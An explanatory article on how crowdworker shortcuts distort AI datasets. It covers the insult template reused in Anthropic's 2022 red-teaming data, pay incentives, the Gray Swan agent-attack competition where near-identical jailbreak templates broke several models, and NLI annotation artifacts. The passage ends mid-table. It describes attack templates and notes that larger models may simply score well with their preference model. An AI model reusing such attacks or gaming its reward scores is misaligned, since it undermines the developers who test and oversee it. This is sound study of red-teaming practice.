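# Template attacks and other shortcuts by crowdworkers: how low-effort data meets the instructions and distorts AI datasets

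## Paid data work and why it rewards shortcuts

Crowdworkers produce or judge data for pay, usually per task and through an online platform. Developers use a lot of this work to train and test AI systems, but some of it meets every stated requirement of a task while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple case at the AI company Anthropic. Some of the people hired to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour kept reusing the sentence "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only X and Y.

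A fixed sentence with slots like this one is a template. Trying deliberately to make an AI system behave badly, in order to find and measure its faults, is red teaming, and a red-team attempt that someone makes by filling in a template is a template attack. (In cryptography the same phrase has an unrelated meaning, a way of recovering secret keys from a device's power use or other physical signals.)

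Anthropic had told the workers to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and insults met that instruction. But the company was paying to learn where its models fail and to gather material for fixing them. The first few insults serve that purpose. The fortieth, which fills the same template with a different group of people and a different letter, adds almost nothing, even though it costs as much as the first.

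### From posting to payment

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform behind much of the research on this subject, a researcher or company, called the requester, posts a description of a task and a price. Workers choose a task, follow the instructions and submit the result. If the requester approves it, the worker receives the fee and sometimes a bonus. A worker whose submission is rejected gets nothing, and their approval rating, the share of their past submissions that requesters have approved, falls. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that this rating works as a reputation score. Many requesters admit only workers whose rating is above a minimum, commonly 90 percent.

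A piece rate is pay per completed task. The acceptance rule is the test, stated or unstated, that a submission must pass to earn that pay. Nobody can closely read thousands of entries, so in practice the requester may check only whether the worker filled in every box, wrote enough words and correctly answered a few questions whose answers the requester already knew.

Four kinds of data matter most here, and the gap between the rules and their purpose differs in each. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example inputs paired with desired outputs, workers write the examples. The requester wants variety and good answers but can quickly check only length and format. For preference data, workers read two or more model responses and mark the better or more harmful one, but any click makes a complete record. Workers also write test questions, sometimes on condition that an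 existing model gets them wrong, but a question can be hard for a model without being good. In red teaming, the worker often judges the result as well as producing it. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, had each worker rate the success of their own attempt from 0 to 4.

### Low-effort data and its lookalikes

Low-effort data are entries that pass the acceptance rule but that a worker produced without the thought the requester meant to pay for. This definition depends on effort, which requesters seldom see, and several other things produce patterns in a dataset similar to those of low effort.

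A worker who reads two medical answers carefully and prefers the wrong one has made an honest error, not taken a shortcut. The worker lacked knowledge, so more time or better pay would not help, and a requester who treats the mistake as laziness will reject a good worker. Random clicking takes no thought, and it counts as low-effort data whenever it gets past the acceptance rule. Over many items, though, random answers add noise in all directions, whereas a template repeats the same pattern, which a model can learn as if it were part of the subject. Bots are programs that complete tasks in place of a person. Mechanical Turk forbids them, and a requester who catches one is dealing with fraud rather than with a real person saving effort.

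The pattern hardest to tell apart from a shortcut is one that the requester caused. Suppose a requester shows workers three sample questions that all begin with "How many". Conscientious workers will take the samples as a guide, and the finished dataset will be full of questions that begin the same way. It will look as if the workers had used a template, even though they did what they thought the requester wanted and may have worked hard at it.

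### When a shortcut pays

Whether to take a shortcut is, in part, a question of hourly earnings. Let w be the fee for a task, t_h the time that careful work takes and t_s the time that the shortcut takes. Let a be the chance that the requester accepts the shortcut, and L the loss to the worker, beyond the fee, if the requester rejects it. Assume for now that careful work always passes. The shortcut then earns more per hour when

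[a·w − (1 − a)·L] / t_s > w / t_h

The left side is the expected return on the shortcut, per hour. The right side is the hourly return on care. Solving for a gives the lowest acceptance chance at which the shortcut pays:

a > (w·t_s/t_h + L) / (w + L)

A hypothetical task pays $8.50 and takes 30 minutes with care or 10 minutes with a template. (The fee and the careful time are close to Anthropic's terms in 2022, when a set of five conversations paid $7.50 to $9.50 and workers could finish at least two sets an hour.) Careful work earns $17 an hour. If rejection costs the worker only the fee, the template earns more per hour once its acceptance rate, a, exceeds one third, so a worker can have nearly two in three submissions rejected and still earn more. If rejection also costs the worker $50 in future earnings, a has to exceed about 0.90. The table adds an intermediate loss and a faster template.

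| Time for the shortcut | L = $0 | L = $10 | L = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 minutes | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

In the first column, L is zero, so the threshold is t_s/t_h and doesn't depend on the fee. Doubling the fee and changing nothing else doubles the return on both kinds of work. In the last column, the speed of the template hardly matters, and the worker's choice depends almost entirely on whether the requester will notice.

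Nobody can look up L, because most of it is the damage to a worker's approval rating, which varies a great deal from worker to worker. After one rejection, someone with 20 approved submissions and no earlier rejections falls to 95.2 percent, while someone with 1,000 falls only to 99.9 percent, which makes no practical difference. The main risk for experienced workers is that a requester who spots a template can reject every entry made from it at once. With 120 rejections on top of 1,000 approvals, a worker's rating falls to 89.3 percent, below the usual minimum.

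The inequality assumes that workers care only about money per hour, but Ganguli and colleagues found that their red-team members enjoyed the task and felt a sense of mission about making AI systems less harmful. It also assumes that workers know the value of *a*. In practice they have to guess it, and the experiments below suggest that the guess affects how hard they work.

### Two older theories

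Economists had a general account of this problem well before crowdwork existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay when a job has several parts and only some of them can be measured. In a stripped-down version of their model, a worker divides effort between volume, V, and care, K, and the personal cost depends only on the total, C(V + K). The employer can observe volume and pays a fixed sum plus a rate r for each unit of it. The worker therefore picks V and K to make

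r·V − C(V + K)

as large as possible. Another unit of care is as tiring as another unit of volume and earns nothing, so the best choice for the worker is K = 0. This holds for any r above zero, however small. Set r to zero and the pull away from care disappears: a person who is willing to do some work for a flat wage no longer loses money by putting part of it into quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even where output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the case for rewarding another part that competes for the same attention.

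Their leading example is a proposal to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing skills. Freelance writing is a closer parallel to data work. A publication may pay freelancers by the word and its staff reporters a fixed wage. Holmstrom described the difficulty in a talk that MIT Sloan reported, saying that "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder".

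The result that workers take no care is too extreme for most crowdwork, because requesters usually check something. More realistically, workers take as much care as the acceptance rule can detect and have no financial reason to take more. A flat wage also works only if people will do some work without being paid for each piece, which is less safe to assume of an anonymous worker on a website than of an office employee.

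People also take shortcuts for reasons other than money. A quicker answer to a questionnaire need not earn the respondent more money, but Krosnick (1991) argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* that some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer when a good one would take substantial mental effort. This is known as satisficing. In the weaker form, respondents search their memory incompletely or weigh what they recall in a biased way, while in the stronger form they don't search at all. The resulting strategies he lists include agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving a set of different things the same rating, saying "don't know" and picking an answer at random.

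Preference judgments closely resemble survey questions, so the list applies to them fairly directly. A rater who gives eight responses in a row the same middling score is doing what Krosnick's respondents did. Krosnick argues that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as motivation or ability falls. A requester who sets forty difficult comparisons in one sitting can therefore get low-effort data even without paying a piece rate.

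### Experiments on pay and effort

Higher pay did not improve the work in the best-known early test, by Mason and Watts in 2009, as it should have if people cut corners because the pay is poor. In the first of two experiments on Mechanical Turk, they varied the rate from $0.01 to $0.10 per task and let workers do as many tasks as they liked. Higher rates led people to complete more tasks, but not to do them better. In the second experiment, people did more when they were paid than when they were not, but the size of the rate changed neither quantity nor quality. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, because workers on a higher rate also thought their work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded. The form of payment did affect quality, since paying for a quota produced better work, for less money, than an equivalent piece rate.

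Ho and colleagues reached a different answer six years later. They inserted 20 spelling errors into each of several articles of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them for a base fee of $0.50. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three bonus schemes: no bonus, a $1 bonus for everyone, or a $1 bonus for those who found at least 75 percent of the errors that other workers had found. Across all three schemes, they told half the workers that finding a single error would guarantee the base fee, and the first error appeared before the third line. The other half had no such guarantee, as is normal on the platform.

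Among workers without the guarantee, those offered the performance bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those offered no bonus. So did those given the unconditional dollar, which is simply higher pay. The performance bonus cost much less, at $0.97 per worker against $1.50. These effects are modest, and the tests were one-sided with p-values of about 0.04, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The effects went in the same direction in a separate task that invited 800 workers to judge whether pairs of pictures were identical. Workers paid $1.50 did better than workers paid $0.50, and workers who could earn the extra dollar only by getting 80 percent right did better than both.

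The guarantee produced the result that bears most directly on shortcuts. Among workers with no bonus, those who knew that one error was enough found 1.5 fewer than those who did not know what was enough. With the unconditional bonus the gap was 1.3. Ho and colleagues infer that people on Mechanical Turk always work under a rule of their own guessing: they suppose that poor work may go unpaid and they put in enough to feel safe. The worker, in their model, chooses a quality level q to maximise

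U(q) = p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base fee, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates. A guarantee sets the first of them close to 1 for almost any q, and part of the reason for trying harder goes with it. In the terms of the earlier inequality, vagueness about the acceptance rule keeps the worker's estimate of a low. A worker who submits fifty entries from a template and sees all fifty approved has learned that the estimate was too pessimistic.

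Ho and colleagues use the same model to explain the conflict with Mason and Watts. They argue that in the earlier studies, either the tasks were easy enough to do well whatever the pay, or training had already shown workers what would pass. When workers are unsure what will pass, a larger fee makes extra effort more worthwhile.

There may be a further reason, which these experiments do not isolate. Ho and colleagues let each person do a given type of task only once, so workers could spend the time they saved by skimming only on other requesters' tasks, at those requesters' rates. A higher fee gave them more to lose but did not make a saved minute more valuable. Mason and Watts's workers could continue with more of the same work, so a higher rate also made their saved minutes more valuable. If the fee in the invented case rises by half, to $12.75, and L stays at zero, a worker who can do the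 task only once, and whose time is worth $17 an hour elsewhere, needs an acceptance chance of 0.56 for the shortcut to be worthwhile, up from one third. A worker who can repeat the task all afternoon still needs only one third. Anthropic's red-team members could go on to further sets when they finished one, which makes them more like the worker who can repeat the task.

Bonuses also don't always improve work. A five-cent bonus did not improve proofreading, but across bonuses of up to $1, larger bonuses were associated with more errors found, at a rate of 1.4 per dollar. On two other tasks, a $1 bonus brought no clear overall gain. Workers copying out handwriting already got 95.2 percent of the words right without it. Workers transcribing strongly accented speech got 75.4 percent right and stayed near that level whatever the bonus, apparently because they could not make out the rest. In both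 tasks, people who spent longer did no better, whereas each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more errors found. Ho and colleagues call tasks like proofreading effort-responsive, and suggest running a small pilot and plotting time against quality to see whether a new task is one of them.

All of these tasks had right answers that the researchers could count, so none of the experiments had to measure originality. Extra effort surely also helps workers invent new ways to mislead a chatbot or write training examples unlike the last hundred, but a bonus for originality requires a way to measure it.

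### The terms on which people work

Much of what a requester would call corner-cutting looks different to workers. For *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, a Guardian report, Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate and correct the output of Google's AI products. One rater said that about six months into the job, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said she first heard that quality came before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Raters also described guidelines that changed too fast to apply consistently, and questions on astrophysics or mathematics that they lacked the knowledge to check.

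Google told the newspaper that such ratings are one of many measurements and do not directly affect its models, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Ten interviews cannot establish how common the experience is across a workforce that had numbered almost 2,000 at the higher grade alone. But they complicate the economists' advice, because these raters earned an hourly wage, starting at $16 for generalists and $21 for specialists, and so had no piece rate to distort their effort. A timer and a supervisor with a target can distort effort as a piece rate does, particularly during layoffs like those at GlobalLogic from the start of 2025.

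On open platforms the worker carries more of the risk. In the online labour market that Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov studied, an employer may refuse to pay and still keep the work. In their first experiment, a worker who did not know the employers' reputations did tasks for good, bad and unrated employers. Reputation predicted non-payment and how long the tasks took. In the second, the researchers created employers with different reputations. Those with good reputations attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of those with bad ones, but the work they received was not detectably better. Mechanical Turk workers with a grievance have traditionally had little recourse beyond complaining to Amazon, which can ban repeat offenders, and warning others on outside websites.

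The inequality assumed that careful work always passes. Suppose instead that the requester wrongly rejects one careful submission in twenty, and that each rejection still costs the worker $50. The return on careful work in the invented example drops from $17 an hour to $11.15. At about one wrong rejection in seven, it reaches zero. If the requester's checks are poor, a severe penalty that deters template users can therefore drive away careful workers too. Unpaid screening, such as practice items or a qualifying quiz, also lowers the worker's hourly return on the paid work that follows.

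Some shortcuts are a reasonable reading of a vague task. The proofreaders who knew that one error would earn the fee, and found fewer errors, were not cheating. Another comparison by Ho and colleagues shows how much phrasing matters. They offered one group a bonus for finding at least five errors and another a bonus for finding 25 percent of the errors other workers had found. The article had 20 errors, so the second target could never be higher than five, yet that group found 1.9 more on average. The workers with the fixed target had not stopped reading any earlier in the text. The second group may have imagined a higher target because they didn't know the total.

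The insult template falls somewhere in between. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions fairly open-ended and let workers decide what counted as harmful, so a worker could honestly conclude that the company wanted a supply of offensive replies. They also asked workers to be creative, and most sets of five conversations covered five different topics. A worker who tried the insult question once had followed the instructions, but one who repeated it for each letter of the alphabet was no longer following the request for creativity, which nobody could easily check before paying.

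## Template attacks in crowdsourced red teaming

Anthropic collected the conversations that contain the insult template between November 2021 and June 2022, and released the dataset to the public that August.

### The task and the workers

Before each attempt, a worker wrote a short description of what they planned to try. They then held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, ideally four turns long. At each turn the interface showed two possible replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues showed two replies because a language model can answer the same message in different ways, so a second reply doubled the chances of catching a bad one. Each choice also produced a labelled pair of replies for training. When the conversation ended, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4. After each set of five conversations, they could stop or start another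 set.

All 324 workers were in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the set, and 17 on Upwork, a freelancing site, where it paid $20 an hour. They made 38,961 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues say the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or $1.54 an attempt.

About 50 of these workers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts. They averaged more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. At two sets of five attempts an hour, 600 attempts take 60 hours. Somebody who does the same task for that long has time to learn what passes, and a routine saves them far more work than it saves a person who does six sets and leaves. This doesn't show that the busiest workers used templates, and some of them may have been very good at the job.

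### How the template meets the instructions

The insult template has two slots, X for a group of people and Y for a letter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints the text that the workers saw, so readers can go through the requirements one at a time.

| What the task asked for | What the template supplies |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant say offensive things | An insult is offensive |
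| Don't just go after obvious profanities | The request contains no swear word, and many insults aren't profanities |
| Describe the plan beforehand | "Get it to insult X", with a new X each time |
| Keep to one topic per conversation | One group of people per conversation |
| Talk for about four turns | Four letters of the alphabet |
| Choose the more harmful reply, then rate success | A few clicks |
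| Be creative | Nothing after the first use |

Only the last line fails. The template even resembles one of the four topics Anthropic suggested, which was to ask the assistant about people from different cultures and see whether its answers were stereotypical or offensive, though the instructions also asked workers to make up their own topics.

Anthropic learns from one insult that the model will supply them on request. Asking about a second group shows whether the answer depends on the target, and asking for another letter might show whether the model answers when an insult is hard to think of. After that the results become easy to predict, but a worker can keep making new requests for a long time. A list of 40 groups and the 26 letters gives 1,040 different requests. A worker who uses one per conversation can fill 208 sets of five conversations and earn $1,560, even at the lowest rate of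 $7.50 a set.

Some of this repetition could be useful, because changing one word of a prompt at a time isolates that word's effect. A researcher who wanted to know which groups a model will insult would ask the same question about each one. But that test needs a list of groups chosen for a reason and an equal number of attempts on each. A worker who fills in a template with whatever comes to mind provides neither, and the released data doesn't mark those attempts as parts of one test.

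Ganguli and colleagues do not count the template attacks. In the documentation for the public dataset, they say only that some people used templates and that many of the resulting attacks are "redundant with one another". The number could be a few dozen or several thousand, and it affects how much templates matter for everything below. Each record includes the transcript, the worker's description of their plan and an anonymous worker number, so anybody with the dataset could group similar requests by worker and count them.

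The records also include each worker's platform. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the templates to the incentive for Mechanical Turk workers to finish more tasks in less time. The Upwork members of the red team were paid by the hour and had no such incentive, so if this explanation is right, templates should be rarer among them. The paper does not report this comparison, which would be weak evidence anyway because only 17 people came from Upwork.

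Despite its size, the dataset of 38,961 attempts lacks some successful types of attack that Anthropic's own staff found when they tested the models informally. No worker tried to make the models write malicious code, although the models' training data included computer code. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that the attacks in their dataset were more diverse than those in an earlier, smaller one, but they did not measure diversity in either.

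### Why ratings and review did not settle quality

Neither the workers' ratings of themselves nor the later review by other people measured whether an attempt was new.

Workers reported success in about 35 percent of attempts. Their ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, with more zeros than fours. Some workers couldn't tell how well they had done, because a person who asks for instructions in chemistry or weapons can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one without knowing the field. Workers who use the insult template can see at once whether the assistant produced an insult. Their ratings may therefore be among the more accurate in the dataset, though the accuracy of a rating has little to do with the value of the attempt.

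After collection had finished, Anthropic drew a random sample of 500 attempts on each of two models, less than 3 percent of the total, and had three Upwork reviewers read each transcript. They rated success on the same scale of 0 to 4 and attached up to two of 20 topic tags. A reviewer would have tagged an insult from the template as hate speech or discrimination, and would have given the same tag to an inventive attempt on the same subject. The review form had no field for reporting near-duplicates, and reviewers might well not have seen any in a random sample of that size.

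Even on the question they did answer, the raters often differed. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave a transcript the same rating, averaged over all transcripts. P_e is the share of pairs that would match if everyone chose ratings at random, in the proportions in which the ratings actually occur. The result is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

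Fleiss's kappa for the original worker and the three reviewers was 0.32. Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. In its standard form, kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so a 3 and a 4 disagree as much as a 0 and a 4. When Ganguli and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. They call this "poor to fair agreement".

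If 35 percent of the ratings in the sample were successes, as in the workers' own reports, two people rating at random in those proportions would agree 54.5 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would then correspond to actual agreement of about 77 percent, so two people who had read the same conversation would have disagreed nearly a quarter of the time about whether the attack had worked.

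This weakens any attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced harmful behaviour) that rests on one person's opinion. But better agreement between raters would not have exposed the template. Four raters could give every insult in a run of 50 the same score, and kappa would be high for that run even though the 50 conversations were nearly identical.

### From the conversations to a trained model

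Anthropic used the attempts for both testing and training. It tested four types of model at three sizes, and collected between 1,151 and 3,081 attempts for 11 of the 12 combinations. The other combination was the largest "prompted" model, a general language model that had been shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic collected 17,739 attempts on this model, or 46 percent of the total, because Anthropic needed them for training.

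At each turn in those conversations, a worker had seen a pair of replies and judged which was more harmful. Anthropic used the pairs to train what it called a harmlessness preference model, which scores a reply in its context. A low score means that workers would probably find the reply harmful. The company then used this model in three places.

Anthropic used the preference model in three ways. First, in the models that Ganguli and colleagues label "rejection sampling", the prompted model wrote 16 replies to each message, and the worker saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Second, Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores, to train the prompted model to write replies that the preference model rated well. Third, the preference model scored the replies in every conversation with every type of model, and the lowest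 score in each conversation became one of the paper's two main measures of an attack's success.

A template in the 17,739 attempts could therefore influence both how Anthropic built its safer models and how it judged them. It would probably harm the range of the data more than the individual labels. A worker using the template still had to pick the worse of two replies, and may have picked honestly. The replies came from the model and would have varied even where the requests did not. But a preference model trained on 500 comparisons between insults learns a lot about ranking insults and little about fraud or self-harm. If it scores some kind of harm inaccurately for lack of examples, those errors affect both the training and the score used to check whether the training worked.

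Ganguli and colleagues report as their main result that models trained with reinforcement learning become harder to red team as they get larger. This trend is clear in the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The preference model may have detected an improvement that the noisy human ratings missed, or the larger models may only have become better at earning high scores from it. The paper's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't link the difference to templates. A second measure with different sources of error would have helped, but the human raters agreed too little with one another to fully provide one.

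### What the controls for workers tested

Ganguli and colleagues were aware that a few people had made most of the attempts. In an appendix they checked whether differences between workers could explain their main results, and concluded that they could not. They fitted a statistical model that can be written, in simplified form, as

y_ij = m + u_i + β·h_ij + γ·t_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is the outcome of attempt j by worker i, either the self-rating or the preference model's score. The term m is the average for the type and size of model under attack, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The term u_i is a constant for each worker, higher for those whose attacks generally succeed. Two more terms adjust for how harmful the worker's written plan sounded (h_ij) and whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk (t_i), and e_ij is whatever the other terms don't explain. Including all these terms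 left the differences between the models much as before.

That is a good answer to the worry that the models that looked safer had just happened to face weaker attackers. It also keeps a very busy worker with an unusual success rate from skewing the averages. But it does not test for repetition. If a worker makes 100 attempts, 20 of them from the insult template, the constant u_i shifts all 100 by the same amount. The equation has no term for the extra similarity among the 20 insults, so each counts as new evidence.

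A constant for each worker also can't correct for a template that works on some models and fails on others, because the constant is the same whichever model the worker attacks. Suppose the plain language model answers every insult request and the model trained with reinforcement learning refuses them all. Each use of the template then widens the measured gap between the two models, even though every use shows the same difference.

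Random assignment is a better defence. Workers did not choose their models or know which one they had, so no model should have received far more than its share of templates. But Anthropic needed attempts on the prompted model to build the filtered and retrained models, so it must have collected the data at different times, and workers' habits may have changed in between. Random assignment also does not stop near-copies from making a success rate look more precise than it is. A direct test would keep one attempt from each group of near-copies and repeat the comparison, but the appendix contains no such test.

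### What later exercises paid for

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers for completed sets of attacks, whether or not the attacks worked or were new. At the time, professionals who manage people exposed to disturbing content advised the company to pay for time instead of quotas, because quotas add to the stress. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers, who earned at least $20 an hour, and says it could do so only where the platform allowed it.

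Other red-teaming exercises have since paid participants differently. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 accounts of red teaming, of which 38 involved people and the rest automated methods. Of the exercises they describe in detail, one at the Korean university KAIST paid participants $38 for a short session on stereotypes, and another paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Fixed pay gives participants no financial reason to submit copies of an attack, but also none to look for another good one. Several exercises have offered prizes instead.

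The largest public example is a competition to attack AI agents, which are systems that can take actions with software tools as well as produce text. Gray Swan hosted it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Prizes totalled $171,800. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, known as breaks, against 22 models, across 44 forbidden behaviours.

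Much of that money rewarded quantity. According to the rules on Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page, the 100 people with the most breaks shared $45,000, and all participants shared another $45,000 in proportion to their breaks. The organisers split this second sum into three pools of $15,000 for successive stages of the competition, so each break would be worth $5 if participants achieved 3,000 in a stage, but only $1 if they achieved 15,000. Another $25,800 was for people who were first to achieve particular breaks.

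Unlike a plain piece rate, these rewards were only for successes, and participants did not decide what counted as one. An automated judge made the first decision, and human experts from the British and American governments' AI safety institutes could rule on appeals. The rules also gave no extra credit for breaking the same model on the same behaviour twice, so reusing a template to get more insults from the same model would not have earned more.

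The same attack could still earn money again on a different model or behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours there were up to 968 combinations, so an attack that worked on many of them was worth far more than one that worked on a single target. Participants did reuse attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of successful entries aimed at different behaviours and found clusters that were almost identical. Each cluster shown in the paper covered at least five behaviours and two models, and the paper describes some of them as sharing a single template. Most successful attacks, however, were specific to one behaviour and one model. The paper doesn't report what share of the 62,000 breaks came from reused text.

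Not all of this is low-effort data. Developers need to know if one piece of text defeats many models, and trying it widely is the only way to find out. Zou and colleagues present the reuse as evidence that the models share weaknesses. It becomes a problem if someone treats the total number of breaks as the number of different weaknesses. When Zou and colleagues turned the entries into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for later models, they applied a stricter automated judge and then took no more than five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700 attacks. The limit stops any one combination from filling the benchmark, but the same template can still appear under several combinations.

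Participants could also fail many times, with an average of 29 attempts for every break. The rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators, mildly discourage this. They set no penalty for failed attempts, but ties go to the participant with the higher share of successful submissions.

| Exercise | What earned money or rank | What a near-copy earned |
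|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mechanical Turk | Each completed set of five | The full fee |
| Anthropic, Upwork | Each hour | Nothing extra |
| KAIST and cybersecurity studies | Taking part | Nothing extra |
| Gray Swan competition | Each break, total breaks and first breaks | Nothing on the same target, full credit on a new one |

None of these exercises varied the payment while keeping the rest the same. They also differed in who took part, what the target was and who judged success, so the table can show only what each rule rewarded, not how much repetition it caused.

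### Instructions as a separate influence

The wording of the task changes results even when the attackers have no financial incentive. Feffer and colleagues tested this using language models as the red team, with no human participants.

The researchers began with the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022 and those of the Gray Swan competition. A model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific danger. This gave 45 versions. An attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran them against five target models. Another model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, with 6 or more counting as a successful attack. After discarding responses that failed for technical reasons, the researchers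 had 20,812 results.

Attacks succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named only a broad category of harm, 16.1 percent at the middle level of detail and 17.3 percent at the most specific. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, more detailed instructions led to fewer successes, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions led to the most. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. Repeating the experiment with an unnamed, more advanced model produced the same main patterns.

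Other differences were larger but are harder to interpret. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time under instructions with examples and 14.4 percent under those without. The success rate was 15.1 percent under instructions that explicitly defined harm and 18.7 percent under those that did not, and it was higher for both short and long instructions than for those of medium length. Feffer and colleagues did not assign these features at random. The examples and definitions came with the original documents, and there were only five of those, so any other difference between the documents could explain the results.

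The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how much they repeated one another, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's open-ended wording encouraged templates or whether assigning each worker a topic would have prevented them. It also used models in place of workers, and models don't get bored or work out their hourly earnings. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are no substitute for research with people. They do show that two exercises can report different success rates for the same model because their instructions are worded differently. They conclude that anyone who publishes a success rate should also publish the instructions, or at least describe them. The same argument applies to the terms of payment, which Ganguli and colleagues did publish, because without them readers couldn't see why the insult template made financial sense for workers.

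## Formulaic examples in training data written by crowdworkers

Crowdworkers also write examples used to train models. Repetition is harder to notice in these examples than in the red-team conversations, because a worker can follow one formula hundreds of times without writing the same sentence twice.

Researchers have studied formulaic examples most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (the hypotheses). Given the premise, one had to be definitely true (an entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (a contradiction). SNLI contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its successor, MultiNLI, has more than 400,000, with premises from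 ten kinds of writing and speech.

### Three quick recipes

After doing this a few dozen times, a worker no longer needs to think much about each caption. The table shows three recipes applied to two invented captions, "A man in a red jacket is mending a bicycle outside a shop" and "Three girls are playing violins on a stage".

| Sentence required | Quick recipe | Bicycle caption | Violin caption |
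|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Swap the details for a general word | A person is outdoors | People are playing instruments |
| Neutral | Add a reason that the caption doesn't give | A man is mending a bicycle so he can ride to work | The girls are playing to win a prize |
| Contradiction | Deny the scene, or put everyone to sleep | Nobody is near the shop | The girls are sleeping |

All six sentences are correct, and a second worker asked to label them would probably agree with the first. SNLI included such a check on about a tenth of its pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's own in 91 percent of cases. But workers judge one pair at a time, so the check can't reveal that thousands of other contradictions also describe someone sleeping.

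A pattern like this is an annotation artifact. It results from how people made the data, and it lets a model predict the label without doing the task. For example, a model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the word "nobody" appears will often be right, regardless of the caption.

### A classifier without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well these clues predict the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without clues in the hypotheses, it could have done no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, it scored 67.0 percent, against 34.3 percent for that baseline. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent against 35.4 when the test sentences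 came from the same kinds of text as the training data, and 52.3 against 35.2 when they came from other kinds. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

The words that hint at each label are consistent with these recipes. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, as do vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". "Tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" are common in neutral hypotheses, where they add something plausible that the premise leaves out. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction, as does "cat", probably because so many of SNLI's photographs show dogs.

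A hypothesis's length also hints at its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60 percent of entailments have seven or fewer. This fits with workers adding a reason to make a hypothesis neutral and dropping details to make an entailment. Some workers seem to have just deleted words from the premise, since 8.8 percent of entailments use only words found there, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses.

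To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero for a word that is equally common under every label, positive where the word is more common under a label than it is overall, and negative where it is less common.

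Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and 600 of them contain "nobody", including 540 contradictions. Then p(word, class) is 540/30,000, or 0.018, and p(word) · p(class) is 0.02 × 1/3, or 0.0067. The word appears in contradictions 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest PMI | Highest PMI after adding 100 to each count |
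|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 20 | 40 | 540 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| outdoors | 450 | 75 | 75 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| walking | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
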